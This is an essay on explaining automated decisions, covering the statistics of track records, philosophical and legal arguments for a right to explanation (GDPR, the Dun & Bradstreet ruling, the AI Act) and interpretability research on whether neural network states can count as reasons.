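Suppose the hospital tests its network on 300 infants and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, it would have a 99 per cent chance of being right about each infant. If the cases are independent, its chance of being right about all 300 is:

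0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5 per cent

At any higher error rate, a perfect score would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. The 95 per cent refers to the method, which sets the limit too low no more than one time in twenty. With thirty cases, all correct, the limit would be about 10 per cent, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000.

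A record of "no mistakes in 300 cases" can also include very few difficult cases. If only six of the infants had sepsis, the evidence that the network can detect it comes from just those six. A network that missed 39 per cent of infections would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all six, since 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. The hospital could be confident that false alarms were rare but still know little about how often the network misses infections.

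The nurse's record is weaker still. If she has had this feeling about a dozen infants and been mistaken twice, she was right 83 per cent of the time, but with so few cases her true rate could easily be anywhere from about 52 to 98 per cent. Professional chicken sexers sort about a million birds a year, so their record is long enough that nobody needs to ask them for reasons.

The calculation is also valid only if the cases are independent and future cases are of the same kind. Three hundred readings from the same ten infants would not be 300 independent cases, and results from 300 full-term infants would not show how the network performs on premature ones.

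### New conditions and hidden criteria

A record is therefore a poor guide when conditions change. The University of Alberta, which keeps five heritage breeds of chicken, reports that its chicks were not what expert chicken sexers were used to seeing. Horsey describes a similar problem for bird-watchers, who often recognise a species by its general look without picking out separate features. A crowd once gathered to see a distant wading bird that nobody could identify because it had lost its tail. When it came closer, they saw that it belonged to a very common species.

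The bird-watchers knew that they were puzzled, but a network may give a score of 0.93 to an unfamiliar infant as well as to a familiar one. Suppose it has learned that infants whose temperature is recorded often are more likely to have sepsis, because nurses take more readings when they are worried. Its record might be excellent, although its scores would partly reflect the nurses' own suspicions. If the hospital then fitted every infant with a probe that recorded temperature continuously, the network might raise false alarms across the ward.

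A bad criterion can also do harm while conditions stay the same. Suppose one patient in a hundred drives a red sports car, and the organ algorithm treats one in ten of those drivers unfairly. Then one decision in a thousand is unfair. There is a 74 per cent chance that a sample of 300 decisions contains no unfair ones, and an auditor who looked only at the overall results would probably not notice one if it were there.

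Defenders of records can reasonably reply that when conditions change, we can collect a new record. A drug trial in adults does not show that the drug is safe for newborn babies, so doctors test it on babies rather than insisting on a full account of how it works. An explanation would not remove the need for a test. Even if the hospital knew exactly how the network used temperature readings, it would still have to test how well the network performed with the new probes.

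But someone has to realise that a new test is necessary. Hospitals change constantly, and they cannot repeat a trial every time they buy equipment or alter a shift pattern. If they knew what the network responds to, they could tell which changes matter. Even if engineers knew only that the frequency of temperature readings affected the score, they would know to test the network again before fitting the probes.

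Babic and colleagues recommend looking for hidden criteria by examining who benefits and who loses. They imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy may still be sound if the White patients really are sicker, but the hospital has reason to reconsider it if doctors are failing to recognise illness in Black patients. The hospital can find out which is true by checking what happened to the patients it turned away, without looking inside any algorithm.

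Another safeguard is to control what information the system receives. The philosopher Scott Robbins objected that if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they don't need machine learning. Babic and colleagues answer that people may know which considerations should count without knowing how much weight each deserves. A law school could decide to judge applicants only on their college grades and admission test scores, and use a system to find the best combination. The system could not penalise anyone for owning a red sports car, because it would have no data on applicants' cars. This safeguard works best with a few inputs whose meaning is clear. It is harder to apply to a stream of readings from an infant's monitors, where even the timing may carry information that nobody meant to include.

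An investigator can also submit the same patient's details twice, changing only the car, and see whether the result differs. This is a strong answer to the objection that records leave bad criteria hidden, but relying on it means giving up part of the original view. The investigator is now trying to find out what causes the decisions, like the researcher who altered the films of infants for the nurse. She also has to suspect that the car matters before she can test it. Even a rough explanation can suggest a factor that nobody had thought to check, as when LIME showed that the classifier of wolves and huskies was relying on snow.

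Some decisions also can't have a complete record. A hatchery can check the sex of a doubtful chick by cutting it open. But if a parole board keeps a prisoner in jail because a network rates him as high-risk, nobody will find out whether he would have reoffended if released that day. The board therefore can't count the prisoners it was wrong to keep in, even though it can count those who committed crimes after it released them.

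## The view that people affected by a decision are owed reasons

A prisoner who is denied parole might accept that the parole board's network is usually right and still want to know why it rated him as high-risk. Some philosophers and lawyers think that the board owes him an answer. On this view, he should get an explanation because the decision is about him and he has to live with it, whether or not the explanation also helps engineers improve the network. At least four arguments support such a duty, and they do not all support the same kind of explanation.

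### Planning and contesting

Vredenburgh (2022) begins *The Right to Explanation* with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. and the state executes him a year later without anyone telling him the charge. Because he doesn't know the rules, he could not have tried to obey them and cannot show that he obeyed them. Her real-world example is IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C. introduced to identify poor teachers. The model behind it was complex and commercially secret, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why.

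According to Vredenburgh, Josef K. and the teachers lacked "informed self-advocacy". People who have it can influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She thinks this matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, employers and banks.

A right puts a burden on somebody else, so an interest's importance is not enough to establish one. Following Scanlon, Vredenburgh holds that a right to explanation must protect a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

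To plan, people need to know the bank's rule and what generally causes borrowers to repay their loans. To influence a rule or contest a decision, they need a justificatory explanation, which gives the main reasons for the rule or for applying it to them.

Vredenburgh argues that most people need more than evidence that something is wrong to contest a decision, though a sceptic might say that such evidence is enough. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people do not have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not realise that the employer treats the score as a sign of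 trustworthiness, or that this link is doubtful.

The harder objection is that a short explanation may be too crude to use, while one written for each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers need only describe their rules in general terms, with experts available free of charge to help people understand them. She cites an algorithm that the Australian government used to find people who had received too much in benefits. It treated everyone's yearly income as if they had earned it evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. The algorithm would calculate that she had earned $1,000 every fortnight, and the government might demand money back for the months when she had no income. She could see the mistake as soon as she knew the rule, without learning anything about the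 officials' motives.

This example suits Vredenburgh's proposal because the mistake was in the rule. If the agency had confused the woman's records with someone else's, she would have needed to see her own data. With a neural network, the general rule usually comes from a surrogate model, which may be wrong about her case. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful. Her claim that explanations of algorithms are "possible and cheap" therefore seems optimistic, since LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features matter most.

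### A perfect recruiter that nobody understands

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that an opaque system could wrong people even if it made no mistakes. He imagines GOV-1, an algorithm that chooses candidates for every government job from a questionnaire. In his example, studies have shown that no person or program chooses better, the public trusts GOV-1, and rejected applicants can ask for a review by people. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who wants a government career cannot tell whether to work for high grades or a place on an exchange programme. She also cannot sensibly weigh that career against her other goals, such as raising a family or learning the sitar.

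Vaassen concludes that opacity can undermine autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals. To protect their autonomy, people need to know which changes would reliably affect the result. They don't need minor details, such as the fact that a Twitter name without numerals slightly helps one small group of applicants. Knowing the selectors' conscious motives may not be enough, because a committee with an unconscious bias can reject people with foreign-sounding names without any member intending to.

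This is a good argument for publishing criteria in advance, since a student gains much less from hearing about them after she graduates. The argument is weaker when people cannot change the relevant facts. A prisoner cannot alter his past convictions, and the infant's parents could probably have done nothing to prevent the alarm. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, points out that knowing about such facts can still be useful. For example, a patient whose insurer refuses a claim because of an existing illness can look for a different insurer.

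Publishing criteria can also do harm, as Vaassen admits. If GOV-1 favours graduates of expensive private universities, rich families will benefit most from knowing it. If it favours members of debating clubs, students may join just to improve their applications, and membership will become a poorer sign that someone can argue well.

### Due consideration

Another argument is that anyone with power over someone's life should give that person's case due consideration when deciding, which means taking account of the relevant facts and ignoring the rest. A loan officer who follows an opaque network's score cannot know whether she has done either.

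Suppose applicant A from the lending example earned only £40,000 last year because she was caring for her mother, and has just signed a contract for a better-paid job. If the officer knows that the score depends on last year's income, she can allow for the new job. Otherwise, the officer may ignore the job when she should count it, or count it twice.

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) describe Herbert, a personnel manager, and April, a Black woman whom a hiring system ranks last for a management job. If Herbert thinks April is a strong candidate, he needs to know why the system ranked her last, because the ranking may be based on a weakness he missed or on her race. Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert can be properly responsible for his decision only if he has an explanation of the recommendation. Without one,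 they argue, there may be nobody to blame if the system discriminates. They add that people who expect blame for bad decisions tend to take more care.

However, these arguments show only that Herbert needs an explanation. A well-informed manager could give April due consideration without telling her anything. To conclude that Herbert owes her reasons, we have to add that she is entitled to check how he treated her, which is Vredenburgh's point about accountability.

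Due consideration can also conflict with accuracy. If the bank's network predicted repayment much better than its officers could, an officer who studied every file and overruled the network might refuse loans to more people who would have repaid. Those people may not prefer careful consideration to a loan. The argument for due consideration seems stronger for decisions that pass judgement on someone, such as a criminal sentence, where the person can ask for more than a good prediction.

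### Reasons as commitments

The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer wrote about what people commit themselves to when they give a reason. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) quotes his observation that a reason is typically a rule or principle "broader than the decision itself".

A council official who refuses a man a licence for a market stall because the pavement is too narrow commits herself to refusing other stalls on pavements of that width, unless she can point to a relevant difference. If she then licenses her cousin's stall on the same street, the man can use her reason to challenge the decision. If she had refused him without giving a reason, he would have had little more than a suspicion that she was being unfair.

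The legal scholar Sherwin notes that modern judges openly admit to creating law for future cases when they explain their decisions. This helps people predict what courts will do, but a judge who has examined one case may also settle many that she has not seen. To avoid binding themselves in future cases, cautious officials may give very vague reasons, such as that a location is "unsuitable". The law doesn't always require reasons. Jurors usually give none, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues suggest that discussion among jurors restrains them instead.

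Schauer's point shows what is wrong with some explanations of automated decisions. Suppose the bank tells A that it refused her because £40,000 is too low an income. She then learns that it approved someone who earns £35,000 and spends a tenth of it on debts, which gives him a score of 3.5 × 0.9 = 3.15. The bank must either admit that the refusal was a mistake or mention her debts, and either answer would be more useful to her than the first explanation. But this works only if somebody at the bank takes responsibility for the explanation and A can find out how the bank treated other people. A list of factors that a program generates and nobody at the bank reads may not commit anyone to anything.

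### Counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a kind of explanation that people could use without understanding the system. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to someone's circumstances that would have led to a different decision. To find one, a program looks for the changed facts x′ that solve:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

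Here x is the applicant's actual circumstances, x′ is her changed circumstances, f(x′) is the score she would get after the changes, y′ is the score she needs, and d(x, x′) is the distance between x and x′. The first part of the formula is large if the new score is far from y′, and the second is large if the changes are big. The program gradually raises λ, which sets how much missing y′ matters, until the new score is close enough.

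A needs a score of 3 and has 2. She would reach 3 if she earned £60,000, since 6 × 0.5 = 3, or if she cut her debt share to 0.25, since 4 × 0.75 = 3. To compare pounds with shares, the program divides each change by the amount by which people typically differ from the middle applicant. If that is £20,000 for income and 0.1 for debt share, the rise in income counts as a distance of 1 and the cut in debt share as 2.5.

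The formula also shows why λ has to be high. If A earned £50,000, her score would be 2.5 and the distance would be 0.5. With λ at 1, the total would be 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, lower than the total of 1 for earning £60,000, so the program would recommend a change that still left her without a loan. With λ at 10, the total would be 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, and the program would recommend an income very close to £60,000.

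The choice of scale matters just as much. If people typically differed by £10,000 in income and 0.2 in debt share, the same two changes would count as 2 and 1.25, and the program would recommend that A reduce her debts. Neither scale measures which change would be easier for her. Vaassen, drawing on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, makes this point about mortgage applicants, some of whom could find a better-paid job more easily than move to another district. He suggests offering several realistic options, though he is unsure whether this is practical.

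A can act on this information. She knows that earning £20,000 more a year would be enough, as would halving her yearly debt payments from £20,000 to £10,000, as long as the bank keeps the same rule. But she doesn't know why the bank requires a score of 3, or whether the rule is a good way to decide who should get a loan. If the bank also used her district, the smallest change that would get her the loan might still be a higher income. The bank could then give her a true explanation without telling her that she would have got the loan at another address.

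### Understanding a rule and defending it

Even if A knew the full rule, A might reasonably ask why that is the rule. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two properties of models that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if people cannot grasp how it works, and non-intuitive if they cannot see why its rules are what they are. People can easily understand the organ algorithm's rule about red sports cars, for instance, but nobody could justify it.

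In a more realistic example from Taylor, a bank turns down a mortgage application, and the applicant learns that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. The bank might use loan history because it shows who handles credit responsibly, or only because it correlates with wealth. The second reason is arguably less fair and could entrench existing inequality, but the applicant would hear the same explanation in both cases.

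People often rely on intuition to judge a rule once they understand it. Selbst and Barocas warn that intuition can fail here, because machine learning may discover relationships that are surprising but legitimate. If the law allowed only rules that made immediate sense, we could lose discoveries that might reduce discrimination. They recommend that developers document their choices so that others can ask whether those choices were reasonable. These records would help a regulator more than they would help most applicants.

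### What the law requires

In the European Union, the most important rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 provides this way to appeal but doesn't mention an explanation. A recital in the preamble mentions one, but recitals only guide how the law is interpreted.

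Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision. In the leading case, the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

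The EU Court of Justice decided that CK could ask for the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The word "actually" rules out a plausible story that does not match how the agency calculated her score. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula is not enough, but the Court suggested that it might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Article 15(1)(h) therefore mainly gives people a right to know causes, so that they have grounds for an appeal. It does not oblige the agency to show that its scoring rule is good.

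Companies can still claim trade secrecy, but MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that they must inform an authority or a court, which decides by weighing the competing interests. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency therefore cannot avoid its obligations by saying that its customer made the final decision.

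Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of certain high-risk systems, including many for recruitment and credit scoring. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Explaining the system's role means giving causes, by describing how the system contributed to the decision. The main elements could include the considerations a bank relied on, which comes closer to a justification, but the bank does not have to prove that those considerations were good ones.

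The Act originally set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so its date may not have changed.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. The lender cannot simply say that an applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. An applicant might receive a letter citing "excessive obligations in relation to income", one of the sample reasons on the official form. She could then challenge the decision if, for example, the lender had counted a debt she had already repaid. The law thus requires lenders to name the causes of a decision, but they don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so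 they don't have to justify using it.

### The case against a duty to explain

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that a duty to explain automated decisions could harm the people it is meant to protect. They identify four purposes of legal rules that require people to give reasons: to make decision-makers think harder, to let others contest the decision, to show respect for both sides as autonomous people, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. A judge who has to write an opinion may change her mind when she can't find a good argument for her first view, but a network's score doesn't change because another program will explain it afterwards. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also doubt that most people could use the output of a method like SHAP to contest a decision.

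Explanations can still strengthen authority, and a bad one may do so as well as a good one. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research in which people were readier to comply with a computer's request when it came with a "placebic" justification, which sounds like a reason but contains no information. A bank might write that it refused A because its system had assessed her application. They also cite a survey of several decades of research on explanations, which found that interest in persuading users and increasing their trust had grown, while interest in showing how systems work had levelled off or fallen. Lenders have a motive to prefer explanations that make applicants give up, and A would find it hard to tell if hers was false.

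This is a serious objection to explanations that nobody can check. In CK's case, the expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to hand over a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could verify what the agency told her. Such checks are difficult, partly because other people's data deserve protection too, but a regulator could carry them out on her behalf.

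A duty to explain may also improve decisions by influencing the people who choose the network, even if it doesn't affect the network itself. A bank that had to tell applicants it had refused them because of their district might well stop using district as a factor. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow for some influence of this kind, though they expect it to be small. But at least one company, Dun & Bradstreet, cared enough about what it had to disclose to go to court over it.

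A duty to explain could also discourage good judgements that are hard to put into words. Vaassen reports the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that experts who must justify themselves to the public may use only reasons the public can follow. If the hospital required the nurse to give parents a medical reason for every alarm, she might stop raising alarms she couldn't explain, and some infants would be treated too late. But the hospital could truthfully tell the infant's parents that it is testing their son because an experienced nurse is worried about him, which is a good reason in itself.

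*No right to an explanation* rejects most versions of the supposed right, including one that covers specific bureaucratic decisions. Taylor is also sceptical, because she doubts that anyone can reliably identify what made the difference in the most complex systems, and she thinks a general right would require far more openness than people ever demanded of bank managers. She compares asking an automated system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on you. She recommends judging such systems by their outcomes, for example by whether they consistently favour the rich.

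Examining outcomes can reveal injustices that no single applicant would notice, but it doesn't help A plan her next application or show that the bank used the wrong figures for her. Taylor says it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect autonomy and fairness. Her comparison with the cloud also leaves out the bank, which chose the network and decided what to do with its scores. She replies that companies usually keep their reasons secret too, but the law can require a bank to disclose its reasons even if the network has none.

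## Whether states of a neural network can count as reasons

A bank can have reasons for refusing a loan even if the neural network it relied on has none. It is harder to settle whether the network itself could have reasons. On the causal view, the nurse's noticing something about the infant is her reason for suspicion only if it helps produce that suspicion. The numbers inside a network help produce other numbers, so causes are easy to find there. It is much less clear how any of those numbers could represent an infant, or how what they represent could affect the output.

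### Fodor's answer

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor worked on the same difficulty about brains and took his answer from computers. Suppose a hospital program holds two lines of text, "SKIN MOTTLED" and "IF SKIN MOTTLED THEN INFECTION LIKELY". It compares the letters after "IF" with the first line and, since they match, writes "INFECTION LIKELY". The program responds only to the shapes of the letters, not to their meaning. But its designer has arranged for the lines to follow one another as the thoughts they express should, so if the first two are true, the third is true as well. The philosopher Kuczynski explains that it is easy to build a physical setting in which "P" and "if P then Q" are followed by "Q".

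Fodor thought that people reason in a similar way, using a mental language whose sentences are physical states of the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, these sentences have parts that combine like words, and mental processes respond only to their form. The nurse's thought that the infant's skin is mottled would be one of these sentences. Its form would produce its effects in her brain and also reflect its meaning, so the same state could both cause her suspicion and be a reason for it. Davidson had no method for identifying which events in a brain are reasons, but if Fodor was right, we could in principle identify them by looking for these sentences.

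Fodor's theory does not guarantee that the reasons are good. A program that contained the rule "IF SKIN MOTTLED THEN HEALTHY" would apply it just as smoothly. The form of a symbol in the brain also does not explain why it stands for mottled skin rather than measles. Fodor needed a separate theory for that, and proposed, roughly, that a mental symbol stands for whatever normally causes it.

### Networks without sentences

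A sub-symbolic network contains no sentences, and in 1988 Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this makes such networks a poor model of thought. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they compare two machines that can both get from "A and B" to "A". One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes "P". This single rule takes it from "mottled and limp" to "mottled" and from "cold and pale" to "cold", because the shorter expression is physically part of the longer one.

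The other machine is a network in which one unit, labelled "mottled and limp", excites another, labelled "mottled". Although the first label contains the second, neither unit is part of the other. An engineer could just as easily have connected the first unit to one labelled "not mottled". Swapping all the labels wouldn't change how the network works, because the labels are, as Fodor and Pylyshyn write, "not part of the causal structure of the machine".

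Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the ability to think one thing brings with it the ability to think related things. Anyone who can think that the nurse called the doctor can also think that the doctor called the nurse. That is easy to explain if both thoughts are made of the same parts, but a network might learn to represent one and not the other. They accepted that a network could carry out the operations of a symbol-using machine, as transistors do in an ordinary computer, but argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware. *Systematicity redux* (2009) defends this challenge, but notes that some critics denied that thought has such a regular structure.

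The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had argued that the states of a network have meanings, but finer ones than words have. A traditional program has a single symbol for coffee, while a network might have many active units for features such as a hot liquid, a burnt smell and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that psychologists had long broken concepts down into features, and that a list of features still has no sentence-like structure.

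Smolensky's better reply was mathematical. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, describes its aim as giving networks a syntax, and processes that respond to it, without turning them into traditional symbol machines. A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose a network represents the nurse by the numbers (1, 2) and the doctor by (3, 1). To represent a call, it adds the caller's numbers to those of the person called, and then subtracts the second pair from the first:

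- The nurse called the doctor: (4, 3) and (−2, 1)
- The doctor called the nurse: (4, 3) and (2, −1)

The nurse's numbers don't appear in either line, but the network can recover the caller by adding the two pairs in each line and halving the result. This gives (1, 2), the nurse, for the first line and (3, 1), the doctor, for the second. The same calculation works for any two people, so a network that used this code could represent a call in either direction.

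Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that parts which are not actually present cannot cause anything. This objection seems hasty, because later units in the network can respond to the caller even though the information is spread over four numbers. If someone altered those numbers so that the calculation gave the doctor instead of the nurse, the later units would respond differently. But this case is easy because the network's designer chose the code. When a network learns from examples, researchers have to find out whether there is a code at all.

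### Whether one belief can cause an output

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that there may be no separate beliefs. They began with how people ordinarily explain actions. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do either at her office. If she goes, we assume one of these beliefs could have caused her to go while the other played no part. This is Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it.

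Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge sixteen sentences, accepting true ones such as "Dogs have fur" and rejecting false ones. When they trained another network on the same sentences and one more, its weights were different throughout. No single unit or weight stored a particular sentence, and every answer depended on information about all the sentences. They argued that it therefore made no sense to ask which of the network's beliefs had produced an answer. They concluded that if people's brains work the same way, people don't have beliefs as we normally understand them. *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* also finds an apparent conflict between network models and our ordinary view of ourselves as thinkers.

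Their argument would apply to the network on the ward. It may have learned that a swinging temperature suggests infection and that a fast heart rate does too. If these two associations are mixed together in its weights, there might be no fact about which of them led to tonight's alarm.

But a weight can take part in a calculation without making a difference to the answer. The argument is also mainly about what a network has stored. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes stored beliefs from active judgements. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, though she isn't thinking about it. In a network, stored beliefs would be in the weights and active judgements would be in the activations, the numbers that the units pass on when they process a particular input. Only the activations differ from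 one infant to the next. Even if the general lessons stored in the ward's network can't be separated, it might have a distinct pattern of activation for "this infant's temperature is swinging", which would be the closest counterpart to something the nurse noticed.

### Reading judgements from activations

Chalmers wants researchers to look for such patterns. He calls this propositional interpretability because it explains a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to be true. Finding out which concepts are active is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might have the goal of killing humans or of not killing them.

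Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log" that would list a system's judgements and goals as they occur. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A "reason log" would also link each state to the earlier states that had a substantial role in forming it. He admits that there are no broad and reliable techniques for doing this yet. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he allows for "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat could have.

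According to Chalmers, most theories of what a state represents appeal to the information it carries, to how the system uses it, or to both. He describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) that provides evidence of both. They trained a network on the board game Othello, in which players place black and white tiles. They then trained a probe, a simple program that reads a network's activations, to tell whether a given square held a black tile. The probe's success showed that the activations carried this information, but not that the network used it. So Li and colleagues changed the activation pattern for a black tile into the pattern for a white one, and the network made moves that were more suitable for a white tile.

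This is good evidence that a network can have a distinct state that is about one square and affects what the network does next. Such evidence is easier to get in a board game than on a hospital ward, because researchers need to know where the tiles are to train the probe, and in a board game they always do. They also have to decide in advance what to look for.

Stored beliefs have been harder to isolate. In another experiment that Chalmers describes, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They disrupted the activations for the tower's name until the model stopped answering "Paris", then restored the original activations at one place after another to see which brought the answer back. One of the middle layers was especially important. When they adjusted that layer so that the model answered "Rome", it also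 generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

The researchers seem to have changed something narrower than a belief, perhaps a link from one phrase to another. When the altered model received the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could complete that sentence as well as say where the tower is. Changing one belief and leaving the others alone would contradict Ramsey, Stich and Garon, but the experiment may not show that this happened.

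Other methods find concepts without researchers having to list them first. In 2024 Anthropic trained a second network, called a sparse auto-encoder, to rewrite the activations of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The longest version had 34 million entries, about 100 of them nonzero at a time. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. But a concept is not a judgement, since someone can think about a bridge without thinking anything true or false about it.

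Feng and colleagues (2024) came closer to reading whole judgements. They trained probes to detect names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to match each name to its country. Together, the probes could extract a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy". The model linked the two concepts by giving their patterns something in common. Smolensky's code also links concepts, but in a different way.

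### A neuron as a vector of reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) offer what they call a first step towards Chalmers's goal. They treat reasons for belief as forces that vary in strength and can add up. For example, black clouds push someone towards expecting rain, and a bad weather forecast pushes her further.

They apply this idea to a neuron, meaning one unit of a network, by running the network on many different situations and recording the neuron's activation in each. The resulting list of numbers is the neuron's "reasons vector". A situation with a higher number gains probability compared with one that has a lower number. Let b(w) be the probability that someone gives to situation w beforehand, and x(w) the neuron's activation in it. The new probability of a proposition A is:

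(b ∗ x)(A) = [sum of e^x(w) × b(w) over the situations where A is true] ÷ [sum of e^x(w) × b(w) over all situations]

Here e is about 2.718. The rule multiplies the probability of each situation by e raised to the power of the activation, and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The strength of the reason depends on how much this changes the odds of A, which are the probability that A is true divided by the probability that it is false:

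strength = ½ × log(new odds of A ÷ old odds of A)

The logarithm is natural. A strength of zero means the neuron makes no difference to A, and a negative strength means it counts against A.

Suppose there are four equally likely situations, the first two of which show a handwritten 3, and the neuron's vector is (2, 0, −1, −1).

| Situation | Shows a 3? | Old probability | Activation | e^activation | New probability |
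|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.25 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.81 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 3 | No | 0.25 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 4 | No | 0.25 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The probability of a 3 rises from 0.5 to about 0.92. The odds rise from 1 to about 11.4, so the strength is ½ × log(11.4), or about 1.22.

Hornischer and Leitgeb work out what a group of neurons supports by adding the neurons' vectors. Two neurons like this one would give (4, 0, −2, −2), which raises the probability to 0.995 and has a strength of 2.66. That is a little more than twice the single neuron's strength of 1.22, because strengths, unlike vectors, generally don't add up exactly.

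They tested the method on LeNet, a well-known early image-recognition network, which they had trained to identify over 99 per cent of handwritten digits correctly. After calculating the vectors from 1,024 images, they looked for the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against a particular digit, such as 7. They then showed the network a 7 and replaced each of these neurons' activations, a, with m − 3a, where m is the neuron's average activation. For example, a neuron with an average of 1 and an activation of −2 would have its activation set to 7. For every digit except 1, the network changed its answer every time.

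They also tried to make the network give a particular wrong answer, which is harder than spoiling the right one. They showed it other digits and tried to make it answer 7 by setting the 20 neurons that counted most strongly in favour of 7 to m − 5a. They report a success rate of about 60 per cent for every digit except 3, 4 and 9, but later mention that six digits were below 60 per cent. Picking one of the nine wrong answers at random would succeed about 11 per cent of the time, so the vectors seem to capture something that the network uses. However, the changes are drastic and may produce activations that the network would never reach on its own. Making the same changes to 20 randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the effect comes from picking the right ones.

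Hornischer and Leitgeb also tried the method on a small language model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Changing ten of the numbers in its last layer reversed about 98 per cent of its correct answers. They then trained a version of LeNet to have stronger reasons for the correct digits. When they added noise designed to fool it to the images, this version got 44.6 per cent right, compared with 27.1 per cent for an ordinary version.

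### Whose reasons they are

Someone who sees black clouds has a reason to expect rain, but the clouds themselves do not. In the same way, a neuron's activation could give a researcher a reason to think that an image shows a 3 without being the network's reason for its answer.

Much of the calculation comes from the researchers. They gave the 1,024 images equal probabilities, which the network does not store, and chose the propositions by sorting the images by digit. Suppose the writer used a thick pen in the first and third of the four situations. The same vector then raises the probability of "this was written with a thick pen" from 0.5 to 0.85, with a strength of 0.87. Four situations allow 14 propositions that are true in some and false in others, and the vector gives each of them a strength.

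The strengths also depend on how engineers scale the network. An engineer could double this neuron's output and halve the weights on its outgoing connections. The network would give exactly the same answers, but the neuron's vector would be (4, 0, −2, −2), and its strength for a 3 would be 2.66 instead of 1.22. So the exact figure cannot measure how much the network relies on the neuron.

This does not mean that the researchers invent the reasons, because the later layers respond to the neuron in the same way whatever anyone calls it. Interventions can show which description fits that response best. If changing the neuron had the same effect on the network's answers about digits for thick and thin pens, "this is a 3" would describe its role better than "this was written with a thick pen".

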